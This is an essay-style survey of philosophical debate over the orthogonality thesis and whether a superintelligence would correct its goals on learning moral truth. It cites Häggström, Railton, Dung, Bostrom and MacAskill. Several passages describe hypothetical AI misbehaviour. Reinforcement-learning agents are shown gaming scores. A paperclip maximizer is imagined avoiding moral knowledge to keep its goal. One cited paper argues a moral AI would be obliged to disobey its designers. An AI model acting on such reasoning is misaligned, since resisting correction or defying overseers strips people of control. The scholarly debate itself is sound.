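The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximizer, with all its intelligence, couldn't discover that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some more fundamental measure, and change its goal. Häggström replied that the machine's original goal would then have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to pursue, rather than to maximize them.

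If Nora gives up family honour after reading, defenders of the preservation argument can say of her too that she had always really wanted whatever is worth wanting. But this describes her poorly, because she never thought about what was worth wanting until she read the book.

Häggström later conceded that his reply has "a bit of circularity to it". The reply assumes that a machine could have maximising paperclips as a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he was defending. If moral truth changes the goals of every sufficiently intelligent agent, no such agent could keep that goal for long.

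He lists three conditions that would together defeat most of his argument:

- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The third condition requires the moral motive to outweigh all others, whereas most internalists allow that other motives can prevail.

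He is sceptical that all three conditions hold, but he doesn't rule it out. Someone who gave each condition an independent 80% chance of holding would give all three together only a 51% chance. So even a fairly confident moral realist has reason to worry about what goals a superintelligence starts with.

Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that reflection could leave an agent with almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is true, whereas all agents will end up with the same goal if the three conditions hold. There may also be a middle case, in which reflection leads to one of several goals, depending on where the agent starts. The order in which Nora reads her books could matter in the same way.

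### Learning ethics and learning everything else

Intelligence and goals may develop together, although Bostrom's graph shows them as separate quantities. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features may have a common root. If so, designers couldn't remove an agent's moral sensitivity without seriously damaging the rest of its intelligence.

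Much of Railton's evidence comes from child development. To predict what the people around them will do, infants have to learn what those people want and believe, including when this differs from their own desires and beliefs. By age three or four, children question adults' rules that they consider harmful or unfair. Railton also points out that psychopaths tend to have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves as well as for others, unlike the cool masterminds of popular fiction.

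Railton admits that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but he says that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn to drive safely much sooner if they pooled their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage.

This gives an agent that depends on others a good reason to cooperate. A paperclip maximizer would have the same reason as long as it needed partners, but it wouldn't care about them, much like the schemer in Railton's own 1986 paper.

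Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answers Railton, as well as Müller and Cannon, by distinguishing moral reasoning from moral motivation. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do, and at writing ethics papers, but might not care about doing what it ought to do. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to use its moral ability to revise that goal, since doing so would usually mean fewer paperclips.

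This is a good answer to Müller and Cannon, who argue from what a machine could realise. It answers Railton less completely, because the capacity he describes includes responding *appropriately* to other people's interests, not just reasoning about them. But Railton's evidence is about humans, and he doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence must learn as children do.

Dung thinks that to refute the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that some abilities require particular goals. Current AI research gives some evidence that abilities don't require particular goals. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximise a numerical reward its designers choose, and it can become very good at maximising almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some programs that were supposed to play a video game circled indefinitely because that earned more points. Dung leaves open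 whether designers could use such varied rewards to train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

Humans do seem to revise their final goals, so he also has to explain why a superintelligence would be different. One suggestion is that people's final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That would mean family honour was never a final goal for Nora, and it doesn't easily explain why some people starve themselves for a cause. More plausibly, he also suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines but not in humans. The correction argument could then be right about Nora but wrong about the paperclip maximizer.

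Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from text. He also argues that no intelligence could do without such values, because real situations contain too many possibilities for any agent to evaluate them all, and values help it ignore most of them.

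An agent needs some way to decide what is relevant, but a paperclip maximizer could do this by ignoring whatever didn't affect paperclips. It could also use what it had learned about human values to predict people without sharing those values. Even if a model did adopt the values it found in human writing, it would adopt people's mistakes too, and not necessarily the true values, because human writing contains plenty of vanity and cruelty.

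People may find it hard to distinguish intelligence from goodness. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) reports that people infer both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. This tendency might explain some of the appeal of Müller and Cannon's argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### What internalism guarantees

Häggström's three conditions resemble positions that many philosophers hold. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% anti-realism. 41% favoured internalism about moral motivation and 45% externalism.

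These figures don't show how many philosophers accept both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the share could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. It would be 27% if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make it lower. The philosophers most confident that there are moral facts may therefore be less inclined to think that knowing those facts motivates people.

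Dung argues that even the combination wouldn't make a superintelligence good. He assumes, for the sake of argument, a strong internalism on which nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Such internalists still have to account for the professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but is completely unmoved by it. They usually say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. Perhaps the professor uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong.

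The same would be true of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows this to happen, which Dung calls "not comforting." It implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge that killing was wrong.

This creates a problem for anyone who hopes all three of Häggström's conditions are true. If a moral judgement isn't genuine without the right motivation, then a machine without that motivation doesn't know that killing is wrong, however much it has read. Although internalism makes it more plausible that moral knowledge leads to action, it also gives us a reason to doubt that intelligence is enough to acquire that knowledge.

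A defender of the correction argument could reply, as Richard Price might have, that failing to see what is wrong with killing is a failure of understanding, so the machine isn't fully intelligent. One can use the word "intelligent" that way, but the machine might still be better than any human at planning, persuasion and engineering, the abilities that would make it dangerous.

### Aiming a machine at what is right

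If intelligence doesn't produce moral motivation, designers might try to supply it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers giving an AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right and relying on its intelligence to work out what that is. Coherent extrapolated volition would instead have the AI pursue what humanity would want under better conditions.

This proposal is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because doing what is right is one of the goals an intelligent agent could have. The agent could correct all its values except that goal, like the version of Nora whose deepest wish is to care about whatever is worth caring about.

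Designers would also need moral facts to exist and the machine to have a way of finding them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that realist theories disagree radically about what the moral facts are, and that realism provides no method for getting from data about people's behaviour to correct values. Even if realism is true, designers still have to estimate what the moral facts are, and nobody knows how hard that is.

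*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further and denies that morality is a fixed target, because what people consider moral changes with their circumstances. But changes in moral opinion don't show that moral truth changes, just as changes in people's opinions about the planets don't show that the planets changed.

Even a machine that found the moral truth might do something its designers would hate. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. If this view is true, a machine devoted to doing what is right should turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very inefficient by that standard, so the machine would replace them.

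Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep something like the Milky Way for ourselves and let the rest of the accessible universe become hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Hedonium would get about a hundred billion galaxies, so the utilitarian loss would be a tiny fraction of the whole. But only someone who wanted something besides the morally best outcome would ask for this exception. The compromise is an argument for preserving human life even though morality might require giving it up.

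In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares moral truths to theorems, which humans and machines can both discover. For designers who believe in moral facts, this means that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would be morally obliged to disobey them if it found that their list of values contradicted the true one. She adds that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it. Even if there are moral truths, she expects only "a decent chance" that humans and AI would end up with the same values, because what those truths are and how either could discover them are still open questions.

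*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) is less hopeful about building moral agents, partly because such an agent must itself choose to follow moral standards. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, similarly says that an AI would have its own ethics only if it could derive moral principles, intend to follow them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. He thinks current language models can't derive moral principles. An agent with all three abilities could correct itself in some sense, but removing inconsistencies wouldn't necessarily lead it to the truth, since Caligula's values were consistent too.

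If such an agent disagreed with us, we would have to decide whether it had made a discovery or a mistake. Nora has decades of experience of her magistrate's judgement, but we would have no such record for a new kind of mind. We could judge its reliability only by the moral views we already held.

Developers can combine a general ethical aim with more specific instructions. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that it might also give them guidelines on matters such as medical advice. It said these guidelines should never conflict with the constitution as a whole, and that its deeper intention is for Claude to behave "safely and ethically". Developers who want a model to be both safe and ethical have to decide how far it may act on a moral conclusion that nobody else accepts.

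### Would people follow the moral truth?

The same question arises for human societies with superintelligent advisers. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think that even under reasonably good conditions, most people with power are unlikely to come to an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to pursue it.

People already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one wants can both support curing diseases. With enough technology, the hedonist might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the other would consider a disaster. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people today to walkers who started at the same spot and are still close together after ten metres, but may not be after a hundred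 miles.

Better advice might not help, because people can choose what advice they ask for. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is right. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that after years of ethical reflection they would spend the money on strangers instead, but they will probably still buy the present.

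If moral realism is true, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct view to strike most people as strange, even alien. If externalism is also true, people might learn the correct view and not care. If realism is false and what is good depends on each person's idealised preferences, they see little reason to expect different people to reach the same view. Even two convinced utilitarians might disagree about which of countless possible experiences was best.

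They put more hope in trade between people whose values differ. If some people want a familiar kind of utopia and others want as much happiness as possible, the first group could have the Milky Way and the second the other galaxies, and nobody would need to correct anyone's values.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's most important point for the correction argument is that, if internalism is true, people have a reason not to learn a moral truth when believing it would move them to act against their interests. They suggest that this may be why people dislike lectures about their duty to give to charity.

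A paperclip maximizer could reason in the same way. It would only need to know that learning the moral truth might make it care about something other than paperclips. Under Häggström's conditions, such a machine *can* learn the true morality and would act on it if it did. For the correction argument to succeed, the machine must also be unable to avoid learning it, or have some reason to want to know.
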